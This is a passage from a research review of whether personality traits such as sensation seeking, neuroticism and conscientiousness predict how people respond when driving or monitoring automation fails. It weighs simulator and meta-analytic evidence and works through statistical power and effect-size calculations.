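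With a false siren or dashboard warning, by contrast, nothing is wrong with the car's path. If the driver brakes hard to a stop from 35 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car behind travels 23 m before it starts to slow. If it was following at 15 m, it hits the car in front even if it then brakes equally hard. Easing off the accelerator carries much less risk, but Zhang and colleagues' measure does not distinguish it from light braking. A driver who recognises the warning as false and keeps a steady speed may also be responding well.

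People taking over from automation seem to adjust their response to how critical the situation is. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes a simulator experiment in which 30 people took over from conditional automation in 18 scenarios that varied in visibility, following distance and what the car in front was doing. Most people braked in the critical scenarios, and most pressed the accelerator in the others. If researchers counted every slowdown as a good response, they would give drivers lower scores for accelerating even when those drivers had read the situation correctly.

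Those drivers took 3.1 seconds on average to react, with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds. The two-second window that Zhang and colleagues used suits people who already have a foot on the pedal, but in a takeover it would end before most drivers had reacted.

The right response also depends on the kind of failure. Adaptive cruise control can accelerate when it should not, fail to slow down, slow down too little or exceed the speed limit. Firm braking is a good response to some of these failures but an overreaction to others. To say that one personality group responds more safely, researchers would need to define a good response to each failure beforehand, then measure how much room the driver had left at the end.

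### Switching off automation that works

The remaining experiment did not include an automation failure. In a driving simulator, 46 people sat in an automated car on a two-lane country road, stuck behind a slow vehicle in fog. The automation could not see far enough to overtake safely, so it stayed behind the vehicle. Participants could wait or switch the automation off and overtake by hand, which was dangerous in the fog. People who scored high on sensation seeking switched it off earlier, as did people who scored high on impulsivity. The researchers also tested three kinds of feedback from the car, but these made no difference to the decision.

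A rough calculation illustrates the risk the impatient drivers took. Suppose the slow vehicle is doing 50 km/h and the driver passes it at 80 km/h. Gaining the 50 m needed to pull out, pass and move back in takes 6 seconds. An oncoming car at 80 km/h approaches the driver at a relative speed of 44 m/s, so the driver must be able to see about 270 m ahead. If the fog hides everything beyond 100 m, an oncoming car appears a little over 2 seconds before the two would meet.

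The result resembles Hensch and colleagues' finding that sensation seekers accept smaller gaps in traffic, and risk tolerance could explain both. Boredom could also explain the first, since following a slow vehicle through fog is dull. Impulsivity predicted the same behaviour, so it is hard to say how much of the effect is due to sensation seeking. Someone can switch the automation off early because they want the excitement of overtaking, or because they act before thinking. People may also have been bolder in the simulator than they would be on a road, because an overtaking manoeuvre that goes wrong there hurts nobody.

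Leitner, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people took longer to decide about overtaking manoeuvres, which the automation would carry out, when the situation was more critical. The drivers in the fog could weigh up the risk for as long as they liked because a working system was controlling the car. A failure often doesn't allow this, since the person has to act within the time budget. There may also be no exciting option to tempt them. Someone who gives up on cautious automation after 30 seconds therefore won't necessarily respond quickly when automation fails.

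The fog experiment reveals a problem for studies of failures. A participant who switches the automation off before the planned failure never experiences it. If researchers exclude these participants, they lose the most impatient sensation seekers and keep the patient ones, who may be more like everybody else. Requiring participants to leave the automation on would avoid this, but the results would apply less well to ordinary driving, where people can switch it off.

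### Why the results do not add up to one effect

The same sensation seeker could easily pay less attention to the road while cruise control is running, ease off the accelerator when the dashboard starts flashing, and switch the automation off when it drives slowly behind a lorry. These behaviours happen at different times and respond to different circumstances. The findings seem to conflict only if sensation seeking is assumed to make people safer or more dangerous in general.

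In a crash like the one in San Antonio, a sensation seeker who was looking elsewhere, as Rudin-Brown and Parker's results might suggest, would see the stationary Honda late. If Zhang and colleagues' result carried over from manual driving, a disinhibited driver might lift off the accelerator a little more readily after noticing that something was wrong, but that wouldn't help a driver who hadn't noticed. A driver impatient enough to have switched the system off would be driving by hand, probably with their eyes on the road, though possibly at a higher speed.

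The effects can't be added together because the experiments share no common measure, such as how often each group crashes or how much room it has left. They recorded items found per minute and hazard detection times on the track, acceleration in the hacked car, and when drivers switched off the automation in the fog. They also may not have identified the same kind of person. Only disinhibition held up in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, and a person can have a high total score without scoring high on disinhibition.

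The attention result is the most relevant to automation failures, because the drivers were supervising real automation and it is easy to see how a lapse in hazard detection could cause a crash. It also most needs repeating, with more people and longer drives. Zhang and colleagues' result is less relevant to supervision, and the statistics behind it are weaker than they first appear. The fog result is about willingness to use automation.

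### Other evidence

In another simulator experiment, 45 drivers tried two collision warning systems, one with fixed timing and one that adapted to each driver's reaction time. Both systems made all the drivers safer. Drivers who combined low sensation seeking with a habit of keeping long following distances had no preference for the adaptive version. Because the researchers combined the trait with a driving habit, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of sensation seeking. The drivers were also responding to a warning about traffic rather than to a failure of automation.

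No experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to test whether sensation seeking changes how people respond when automation fails. Recent takeover research has looked at other personality traits and at mental abilities. In 2025, *Highly automated driving* reported an experiment in which 118 people aged 20 to 60 had to take over in a simulator and avoid an obstacle. Working memory was the most important predictor of success. Surprisingly, people with greater inhibitory control, which is the ability to hold back an automatic response, were more likely to crash.

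This result may not be related to Zhang and colleagues' finding that disinhibited drivers slowed down more readily, although in both experiments the less restrained people did better on at least one measure. Inhibitory control is an ability that psychologists measure with performance tests, while the disinhibition part of a sensation-seeking questionnaire covers things like wild parties and breaking social rules. A person can enjoy wild parties and still be good at holding back a reflex. Testing whether the two results are related would require measuring both inhibitory control and disinhibition in the same drivers, then making the automation fail.

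## Which other personality traits have been tested?

Sensation seeking is a fairly narrow trait. Many psychologists describe personality more broadly with the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Open people like new ideas and variety, conscientious people are careful, organised and self-disciplined, extraverts are outgoing and energetic, and agreeable people are cooperative and trusting. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, anger, sadness and guilt. Some researchers reverse the scale and call it emotional stability. People usually rate themselves, answering ten or twenty questions per trait in the longer questionnaires and two in the shortest.

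Some of these traits might affect how people respond when automation fails. A conscientious supervisor might keep checking a system that has worked all day, and an anxious one might have less attention to spare when something goes wrong. Extraverts, like sensation seekers, tend to be better at dividing their attention than at sustaining it.

Most of the evidence on these guesses comes from people monitoring screens rather than from drivers. One reason is that the US Army and Air Force have funded or taken part in several of the studies, because automation is turning many military jobs into supervision and they want to know whom to select. Another is that researchers can surprise a driver with a failure only once or twice, and a single braking time is a noisy measure of a person. In a monitoring task, the automation can give wrong advice dozens of times in one session, and the average response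 is a much better measure of how someone typically behaves. The drawback is that people come to expect the errors.

### Watching for threats from a ground vehicle

Szalma and Taylor (2011) describe their experiment in *Individual Differences In Response To Automation* as the first on how the Big Five relate to people's response to automation. They asked 161 college students to look for threats on displays from a simulated unmanned ground vehicle, with help from an automated aid. The aid was right 75% of the time for some students and 95% for others, and students watched either two or four displays. The experiment also varied whether the amount of help matched the changing demands of the task.

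Task demand had the strongest influence on the results. Among the traits, neuroticism was associated with poorer performance, but only in some conditions. Taylor (2012) reported in a later dissertation, *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, that students high in neuroticism were also less likely to agree with the aid when it was right.

That reluctance does more harm when the aid is more reliable. Suppose someone rejects one recommendation in five without looking at the evidence. Out of 100 recommendations from an aid that is 95% reliable, they reject 19 correct ones and catch one error. With a 75% reliable aid, they reject 15 correct ones and catch five errors, which is still a poor result but a much better one.

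Szalma and Taylor found that the effect of a trait usually depended on the task, which psychologists call a trait-by-task interaction. One of their results makes a good example. Extraverts reported more frustration when the task was undemanding than when it was demanding, presumably because they prefer to be busy. To see what this does to an average, suppose that frustration on a 100-point scale follows

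frustration = 40 − 10 × *E* × *D*

where *E* is extraversion (+1 for a typical extravert, −1 for a typical introvert) and *D* is demand (+1 for high, −1 for low). The numbers are invented. The extravert scores 50 when demand is low and 30 when it is high, while the introvert scores 30 and then 50. Both average 40, so a researcher who ignored demand would conclude that extraversion has nothing to do with frustration.

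Interactions like this could explain why studies of the same trait disagree. They are also easy to find by chance. Testing five traits against several outcomes, and then testing whether each link changes with the aid's reliability and the number of displays, gives dozens of chances for a false positive. An interaction therefore needs to appear again in a new experiment before anyone designs a system around it.

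Taylor's dissertation tested whether personality changes the effect of automation. His participants steered an unmanned vehicle through a simulated town while watching its video for enemies and monitoring a map for changes. They had help from either a warning beep or a system that did the driving, and the help either stayed constant or rose and fell with demand. Taylor predicted that people high in neuroticism would benefit less from changing levels of help, and that extraverts would benefit more. The results supported neither prediction. Higher neuroticism again went with worse threat detection, but Taylor found no sign that personality altered the effect of either kind of automation.

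The main effect of neuroticism has therefore appeared twice, though in studies by closely connected researchers using similar tasks. Taylor did not repeat the test with different levels of reliability, so the interactions from 2011 could still be real.

### Two hours with four aircraft

Most takeover experiments are too short to bore people, but another group of researchers deliberately made their task dull. They put 131 students in charge of four simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours, with something to do about twice a minute.

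The aircraft sent back images for two surveillance tasks. In one, the student counted green diamonds among other green shapes. In the other, harder task, the student checked whether the automation had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones. The automation recommended an answer for every image, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to open the image and confirm or change the answer. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

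The researchers recorded three outcomes for each task:

- *Accuracy* was the percentage of decisions that were correct.
- *Dependence* was the percentage of recommendations that the student accepted.
- *Neglect* was the percentage of images that the student never opened.

The Big Five did not predict any of the three outcomes. Across five traits, two tasks and three outcomes, no more of the 30 correlations were significant than one would expect by chance. The traits did not interact with the automation's reliability either.

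The students' mental states predicted performance better than their personality traits did. The students answered questions about their mood and concentration at the end, and the researchers compared the answers with performance in the second hour. Distressed students neglected more images in both tasks. In the diamond task, students who felt engaged neglected fewer images, and those who worried more were less accurate. In the tank task, more distressed students were less accurate when the automation was unreliable but slightly more accurate when it was reliable. None of the states predicted dependence, which is how readily the students accepted the automation's advice.

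These results do not show that distress causes neglect. The students reported how they had felt during the last ten minutes after almost two hours on the task, so doing it badly could have caused their distress. Comparing traits with states also slightly favors the states, because the students filled in the personality questionnaire before they used the simulator.

People high in neuroticism were also more distressed (a correlation of 0.29), conscientious people were less distressed (−0.35), and extraverts were slightly less engaged (−0.19). Neuroticism might therefore affect performance indirectly, by making people distressed. The link between distress and neglect of the tank images was about 0.25, so multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of 0.07 for the indirect effect (0.29 × 0.25). With 131 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be significant, and reliably detecting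 one of 0.07 would take around 1,600 people.

The experiment thus rules out large effects of the Big Five in this task but provides little evidence about small ones. It also partly tests the boredom account. Extraverts found the two hours less engaging, as one might expect of people who like stimulation, but they performed no worse. The researchers did not measure sensation seeking.

### Who becomes complacent?

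Complacency means failing to check the automation, which is different from checking it and getting the answer wrong. Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) studied complacency directly in *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*. Their 48 participants used OpenMATB, a program that gives one person several cockpit-like tasks to do at once. The team collected personality scores, complacency questionnaire answers, task performance and brain activity recordings.

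People low in conscientiousness, high in openness or low in agreeableness were more likely to be complacent. Neuroticism and extraversion made no significant difference.

Yuan and colleagues treat complacency as a single thing when they summarise these results, but a questionnaire and a performance score can measure different things. Someone may admit to trusting machines too much and still notice every error. Measuring complacency also requires a record of how often people checked and a standard for how often they should have. Neither a questionnaire nor brain activity can provide that standard.

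Results call for particular caution when both the trait and the outcome come from questionnaires. A person who likes to appear dependable might claim to be organised on one form and vigilant on the next, so the two scores would correlate regardless of what the person did at the controls. In an experiment with an automated aid for medical screening, people's characteristics predicted how much they said they trusted the aid but did not significantly predict whether they used it. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which has studied the question with 17 military aviators, also considers it unclear how closely reported trust matches actual use.

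With a sample of 48 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between neuroticism and complacency were 0.2, an experiment of this size would miss it about three times out of four. The results are therefore weak evidence that neuroticism and extraversion have no effect. The three effects that did appear may be overestimates, because only large estimates could reach significance.

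The result for conscientiousness makes sense, because careful people check things. The result for agreeableness is more puzzling. Agreeable people tend to trust automation more, and too much trust is a standard explanation for complacency, so one would expect them to be more complacent. Perhaps they check to cooperate with the experimenter rather than because they distrust the automation. If so, they might not keep checking through a year of unsupervised work.

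### Pooling the studies

Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) conducted a meta-analysis for the US Air Force, *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*. They collected correlations between people's characteristics and their performance when working with automation, excluding studies in which people flew an aircraft by remote control without automated help. Because there were few studies of work with automation, they separately pooled research on monitoring and on multitasking, both of which supervisors of automation have to do.

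The table shows average correlations, with larger studies given more weight. Participants rated their own attentional control, which is the ability to focus and shift attention.

| | Working with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attentional control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

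Spatial ability had the strongest link of all with performance alongside automation, at 0.52. Agreeableness had a modest link (0.15), which Brady and colleagues attributed to trust, and openness had no reliable link. The average for extraversion was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.44 to 0.36, so extraversion could substantially hurt performance, substantially help it or make no difference. The interval for conscientiousness was also wide, from 0.08 to 0.42.

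Based on the squared correlations, conscientiousness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance and neuroticism for about 3%, compared with 18% for working memory and 27% for spatial ability.

Brady and colleagues suspected that moderators were affecting the results. A moderator is a condition that changes the strength or direction of a relationship. It is the same idea as a trait-by-task interaction, but seen across studies instead of within one. An average can hide such differences. If the correlation is 0.50 in a study of 40 people and 0.10 in a study of 160, the weighted average is (40 × 0.50 + 160 × 0.10) ÷ 200 = 0.18, which matches neither study's result.

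The wide intervals were one sign of moderators, and the differences between tasks were another. Conscientiousness helped with monitoring but slightly hurt multitasking, and every multitasking study found a negative correlation. Extraversion also gave opposing results for the two kinds of task. Brady and colleagues suggest that conscientious people like to see the details and do things themselves, which helps them watch one display but becomes a problem when there are several. They cite an experiment in which conscientious people relied less on automation under high workload, made more errors and missed more tasks.

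That explanation is plausible, but Brady and colleagues had too few studies of people working with automation to test it. They also had too few to estimate how personality relates to complacency or situation awareness, the outcomes closest to noticing a failure.

Poor questionnaires may have lowered the correlations for personality. Many studies used very short questionnaires, and few reported how consistent the answers were. If half the variation in a trait score is noise, a true correlation of 0.30 shows up as 0.30 × √0.5, or about 0.21. Correcting for this could narrow the gap between personality and ability, although ability tests also contain noise, so correcting for it would raise their correlations too.

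Boredom proneness, the tendency to become bored easily, should be the most relevant trait in this report to the suspicion that sensation seekers supervise badly. Far more studies measured it than measured the Big Five. Its correlation with performance was positive, at 0.31, which would mean that easily bored people did better. But Brady and colleagues explain the result by such people's difficulty staying vigilant, which would make them do worse. Either the sign is a mistake or some of the scales were reversed, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

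### Which results agree?

Neuroticism has the most consistent results. People higher in neuroticism were worse at detecting threats in both ground-vehicle experiments, and the meta-analysis found negative pooled correlations with performance for all three kinds of task. The meta-analysis may include some of the same participants as the experiments, so these findings may not be independent. The two-hour aircraft simulation found no significant effect, but it had only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.17.

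Studies also agree somewhat on how people high in neuroticism treat automated advice. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people into three groups by how their trust in an automated threat detector developed. The group labelled "disbelievers" tended to be high in neuroticism and was the least likely to follow the detector blindly. That fits Szalma and Taylor's finding that people high in neuroticism agreed less often with correct advice. This reluctance hurts performance while a system works, but it could help when the system fails, because people who never fully trusted it have less trust to unlearn.

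Conscientious people did better in the pooled results for monitoring and in Yuan and colleagues' results for complacency. The multitasking studies weakly suggest the opposite, and the aircraft simulation found no relationship. Agreeableness seems mildly helpful in both the meta-analysis and Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but the proposed explanations conflict, since one relies on agreeable people trusting the automation and the other on their not trusting it too much. Openness and extraversion are not consistently linked to better or worse performance.

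None of this is evidence about sudden failures. The aids in the ground-vehicle and aircraft experiments repeatedly made errors without alerting users, but in the aircraft simulation, students with the better automation received about 16 wrong recommendations in two hours, and those with the worse automation received 48. They had also practised for about an hour beforehand with automation that was just as unreliable, so even the first error of the session was no surprise. After each error, the automation carried on working as before.

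A sudden failure, by contrast, comes after the system has been right for hours or months and the person has stopped expecting trouble. The person must then take over the task instead of clicking on a different answer. Yuan and colleagues measured the tendency to be complacent, which might make such a failure dangerous, but not how people respond to one. Brady and colleagues pooled results on overall performance, which a few seconds of failure would hardly affect.

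In Rudin-Brown and Parker's study, a cruise control failed after the 18 drivers had come to trust it. Late intervention was associated with locus of control, which is not one of the Big Five traits.

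## How much does personality predict compared with ability, state and situation?

People take over from automated cars at very different speeds, and personality is only one of several possible reasons. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, who took over from automation at Level 2 or above. The 520 average takeover times, each for one group in one set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry.

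This range mostly reflects differences between the experiments, because averaging hides the differences between the people in a group. To find out which of these differences mattered, the team collected experiments that directly compared two conditions. The table shows the comparisons with a statistically reliable effect.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
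| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task instead of doing nothing | +0.29 s |
| Having a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

Drivers who are given more time to take over can check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. Drivers holding a device have to move their hands to the controls, which can take longer than understanding the alarm.

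The type of hazard also affects how people take over. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), the same people took over for pedestrians and for crashed cars, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable with pedestrians, and faster and steadier with crashed cars. The extra tasks affected how they controlled the car less than the type of hazard did.

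Age was the only lasting personal characteristic in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Six experiments compared younger and older drivers, in one case 20-year-olds with 70-year-olds, and found no consistent difference in takeover time. Older people react more slowly in laboratory tests, but takeover time also depends on how soon drivers want to act, and a cautious older driver may take over promptly even when there is no need to.

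The meta-analysis contains no estimate of personality's effect. Each group included people with high and low trait scores, so averaging across the group would have hidden the effect of a trait. Zhang and colleagues recommended that future research on age also record sensation-seeking scores.

The effects in the table also depend on the conditions that researchers chose. An experiment that compares a 5-second time budget with a 20-second one will find a bigger effect than one that compares 5 seconds with 7, but researchers can't vary a participant's extraversion in the same way. There is therefore no fixed ratio for how much more the situation matters than personality.

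### Spare capacity

Comparing traits with states is easier when a study measures both in the same people. In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) had 57 drivers each take over nine times in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway with a 100 km/h limit and issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach two crashed vehicles. The amount of traffic varied between takeovers, as did the difficulty of a memory task drivers did while the car was in control.

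After each takeover, drivers rated from 1 to 5 how demanding it was and how capable they felt. Liang and colleagues subtracted demand from capability to get *perceived spare capacity*. A driver who rates capability at 4 and demand at 3 has a spare capacity of 1. Spare capacity is a state, because the same driver might score −1 in heavier traffic.

At the end, the drivers also answered questions about 13 lasting or slow-changing characteristics. These included age, gender, annual mileage, trust in the automation, attitude to risk and whether they took over patiently, anxiously, angrily or recklessly. The team then trained a machine-learning model to predict takeover time from different sets of information.

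| Information given to the model | Variation in takeover time explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 characteristics | 1.2% | 1.00 s |
| Spare capacity | 13.2% | 0.94 s |
| Both | 13.7% | 0.94 s |

Spare capacity was a much better predictor than the characteristics, and adding the characteristics to it did not significantly improve the predictions. But spare capacity explained only about 13% of the variation and reduced the average error by only 0.06 seconds.

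Another result from the same experiment looks far more impressive. When Liang and colleagues grouped the takeovers by spare capacity and averaged each group, the averages fell almost exactly along a line:

average takeover time = 3.01 s − 0.33 × spare capacity

The correlation was −0.98 for averaged data, but averaging removes most of the variation between individual takeovers. A car has to handle individual takeovers, and for those the model's predictions correlated only 0.40 with the actual times.

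Another problem is that drivers rated their spare capacity after the takeover. Two of the eight statements they rated were that they had responded promptly and that the time left to take over had been short. A driver who had used five of the seven seconds had good reason to agree that time was short. Slow takeovers may therefore have lowered the spare-capacity ratings, rather than low spare capacity causing slow takeovers. A car would also need an estimate of the driver's spare capacity before the takeover, when these ratings are not yet available.

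Traits may still affect takeovers even though they didn't improve predictions beyond spare capacity. Suppose that anxious drivers feel overwhelmed by a takeover, and that this lowers their spare capacity by one point. According to the line above, they would take over 0.33 seconds later. Once the model includes spare capacity, anxiety adds no information, even though it caused the whole delay.

Some evidence supports the start of this chain. The 13 characteristics explained about 20% of the variation in spare capacity, slightly more than the traffic and the memory task did together (18%). Trust in the automation and an anxious way of taking over were the most influential characteristics.

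However, the characteristics would explain little of the variation in takeover time through spare capacity. If they explain 20% of the variation in spare capacity, and spare capacity explains 13% of the variation in takeover time, then by this route they should explain about 0.20 × 0.13 = 2.6% of the variation in takeover time. On their own they explained 1.2%, which is better evidence against a large effect than their overlap with spare capacity.

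The drivers' characteristics explained almost nothing, even though the model may have had an unfair advantage. Liang and colleagues describe splitting their data at random into training and test sets. If takeovers by the same driver ended up in both, the model could have learned to recognise drivers from their profiles.

These results don't rule out an effect of sensation seeking, because the team did not use a sensation-seeking scale or a Big Five questionnaire. The closest measure was the risk-attitude scale, which included a statement about enjoying pushing a car to its limits. The drivers also knew that a request would come within about a minute. Liang and colleagues describe the situations as not time-critical and warn that the results may not hold for sudden failures.

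### Ability

Mental ability should matter more in takeovers that require quick thinking. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers had been reading for about six minutes when the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the next lane. Drivers could merge between these cars, slow down and merge behind them, or stop. Of the 113 drivers in the final analysis, 63 avoided a collision.

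The best predictor of success was a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People watched squares light up on a grid and then repeated the sequence. Those who remembered two more squares (one standard deviation) had 56% higher odds of avoiding a collision, which would raise a 50% chance to 61%. Good hand-eye coordination and high annual mileage also predicted success.

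The drivers had only about five seconds to look up, find the cars behind and judge their speed before the nearer one entered the blind spot. Working memory probably helped them combine this information. Those who avoided a collision later recalled the other vehicles' positions and speeds better.

By contrast, drivers with better inhibitory control were less likely to succeed. Those who were one standard deviation better at cancelling a movement at the last moment had 34% lower odds of success, and those who were better at ignoring distracting arrows had 30% lower odds. The researchers suggest that people with strong inhibitory control concentrated so hard on their reading that they had trouble turning away from it, but could not check this because they did not track the drivers' eyes.

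The model correctly predicted the outcome for 70.8% of drivers. Predicting that everyone would succeed would have been right for 63 of the 113 (55.8%), so the tests improved the prediction by 15 percentage points. That improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the model's five predictors by comparing 32,767 combinations. The best of so many combinations will tend to fit the people in the experiment better than it fits new drivers.

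The model performed better on the real data than on any of 10,000 shuffled versions. But the researchers seem to have shuffled only the five predictors they had already chosen. If so, this test does not account for the search that found those predictors. When they examined each measure separately, only the memory test and the test of cancelling a movement distinguished drivers who crashed from those who did not. Neither difference would have remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

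The working memory result is still more believable than the inhibitory control result because it agrees with the US Air Force's meta-analysis, in which working memory was more closely linked to performance than any personality trait was. The driving experiment cannot add to that comparison because the researchers did not measure personality.

Working memory may matter even more when several things fail in a row. People sometimes fix their attention on the first failure and respond late to the next, which psychologists call *cognitive lock-up*. For *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center had 85 students monitor simulated flight and engine displays similar to those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed, and then an engine did. Students with better working memory were quicker to correct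 the autopilot failure and to switch their attention to the engine.

Jipp found that working memory and the ability to sustain attention influenced reactions to the later failure more than reactions to the earlier one. An experiment with a single failure could therefore underestimate how much ability matters. It could also miss an effect of sensation seeking, since high scorers tend to be worse at sustaining attention, although Jipp's experiment was about ability, not personality.

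### Driving style

How someone normally drives reflects both skill and temperament, and can be measured without a questionnaire. De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (*Once a driver, always a driver*, 2024) had 38 Porsche employees aged 40 or under drive a simulator by hand. They overtook lorries, followed another car and drove round a course with sharp bends and narrow sections. Later, usually on another day, most of them watched a comedy series while the simulated car drove itself at 130 km/h. They had to take over six times to avoid roadworks, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds' warning.

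Drivers who kept a longer following distance in manual driving slowed down more after a takeover, with a correlation of −0.45 between following distance and lowest speed. They also left themselves more time before the roadworks (0.43). Both links held after adjusting for driving experience. People who changed lanes slowly in manual driving also did so after a takeover (0.66), though adjusting for experience reduced this correlation to 0.48. Experienced drivers may simply have been better at handling the simulated car's sensitive steering.

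Driving style mainly predicted what people did after putting their hands on the wheel, and was not strongly linked to how soon they did so. This would be expected if risk tolerance affects the choice of manoeuvre more than it affects reaction speed. A study that recorded only takeover time would have missed most of this relationship. De Winter and colleagues did not measure sensation seeking, so their results cannot show whether it contributes to driving style.

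They also point out that a single reaction time is an unreliable measure of a person, which makes any link with personality look weaker than it is. The correlation that researchers should expect to see is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trait score × reliability of reaction time)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, the trait score has a reliability of 0.8 and a single reaction time has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would be about 0.15. Averaging six reaction times would raise their reliability to about 0.72 and the observed correlation to about 0.23. But people who take over repeatedly come to expect it, as in the monitoring tasks, so the failures are no longer sudden.

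### How many people would a study need?

Small samples make weak effects even harder to find. In an experiment with *n* people, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it is larger than

*t* ÷ √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

where *t* is a standard statistical threshold, between 2.0 and 2.1 for the samples here. The table applies this to the three experiments on sensation seeking, and shows how often a study of each size would detect a true correlation of 0.2.

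| Experiment | People | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control on a test track | 18 | 0.47 | 12% |
| Car that seemed to be hacked | 32 | 0.35 | 19% |
| Slow vehicle in fog | 46 | 0.29 | 26% |

These figures assume a simple correlation with one result per person. The researchers also used other methods, so the figures are only a rough guide to what each experiment could detect. If sensation seeking had a correlation of 0.2 with takeover time, an experiment with 18 people would miss it nearly nine times out of ten.

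Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 18 people, a correlation must be at least 0.47 to count as significant, which means explaining 22% of the variation. A true correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% (0.2²), so any experiment of that size that found a significant correlation would overstate the share of variation explained more than fivefold.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r*, researchers need about

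*n* = 3 + (2.8 ÷ *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

For a correlation of 0.2, *z* is 0.203 and the experiment needs about 194 people. For a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 782. If measurement noise reduces a true correlation of 0.30 to 0.15, as in the example with a single reaction time, the requirement rises from about 85 people to about 360. Few takeover experiments are that large, and most of those in the meta-analysis had samples of about 20 people.

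A trait that explains 4% of the variation in takeover times can still matter. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1 second, people who score one standard deviation above average on the trait would be 0.2 seconds slower than average, and a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 m in that time. Using a handheld device causes a delay several times as long.

Yet crashes depend on the slowest responses, and a small shift in average takeover time can change how common slow responses are. Suppose takeover times follow a bell curve and a driver crashes if the takeover is more than two standard deviations slower than average. If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with takeover time, people one standard deviation above average on the trait would crash in about 3.3% of failures, and people one standard deviation below average in about 1.2%. Real takeover times have a longer tail than a bell curve, so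 the figures would differ. A trait could therefore matter to an insurer or regulator dealing with millions of drivers, even if it is almost useless for predicting how one driver will respond to the next failure.

### Adapting to the driver

Researchers hope to use these predictions to give each driver a suitable amount of warning. According to Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz allows ten on the road. A fixed time budget may be too short for some drivers, but a much longer one can make a takeover request look like a false alarm, particularly if drivers cannot yet see the problem. Liang therefore argues for time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation.

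This would work only when the car can detect a problem well in advance, such as roadworks or the end of the stretch where it can drive itself. If an obstacle suddenly appears, the car can't give the driver extra time. Liang excludes such emergencies from the proposal and says the car needs an automatic fallback for them. The proposal also would not help with silent failures, because they come with no takeover request.

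Even for a planned takeover, knowing more about the driver may not help much. Predictions are imperfect, so the car would have to add a safety margin. If the margin were twice the root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors) of the models that Liang and colleagues tested in 2025, it would be about 2.43 seconds using spare capacity alone. Adding all 13 characteristics, which would require drivers to fill in questionnaires, would shorten it by about 0.003 seconds, too little for them to notice.

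A driver's current state is a more promising predictor, partly because a car can monitor it as it changes. De Winter and colleagues describe an earlier system that used the time drivers spent looking away from the road, what else they were doing and how complex the traffic was. It could have warned drivers before 63% of poor takeovers and would have given no warning before 87% of adequate ones. If one takeover in ten were poor, 1,000 takeovers would produce 63 useful warnings and 117 unnecessary ones. That many unnecessary warnings might be acceptable if each were a gentle reminder to look up, but they would be irritating if the car slowed down every time.

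A car could also learn from how its owner drives by hand. De Winter and colleagues suggest that it could start slowing down before a takeover if the driver is likely to brake anyway. This would use a lasting characteristic of the driver without measuring personality. Manual driving behaviour predicts the takeover manoeuvre fairly well, although so far only in a simulator.

Personality could still be useful for deciding how to alert someone. In a 2025 experiment, spoken takeover requests improved drivers' responses when they matched the driver's personality. This is compatible with the finding that a trait hardly predicts takeover time, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose extraverts take over 0.2 seconds sooner after a forceful request than after a calm one, and introverts do the opposite. With equal numbers of both, matching the voice to the driver would save an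 average of 0.1 seconds compared with using one voice for everyone.

To show that matching causes a benefit like this, researchers need to give each type of driver both matched and mismatched requests. Otherwise, one voice might simply be clearer or more urgent for everyone, in which case every car should use it. They would also need to compare the benefit with that from simpler changes. Adding a sound or vibration to a purely visual request shortened takeover times by about 1.4 seconds in the few experiments that Zhang and colleagues could compare, and a manufacturer can make this change without knowing anything about the driver.

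## How do cars differ from aircraft, control rooms and remote operation?

Most experiments on sudden automation failures test one car driver who has no special training and a few seconds to act. Airline pilots, power-plant operators and people who operate vehicles remotely also take over from automation, but under different conditions. A trait that slows drivers' responses might do more harm in those settings, or it might do none.

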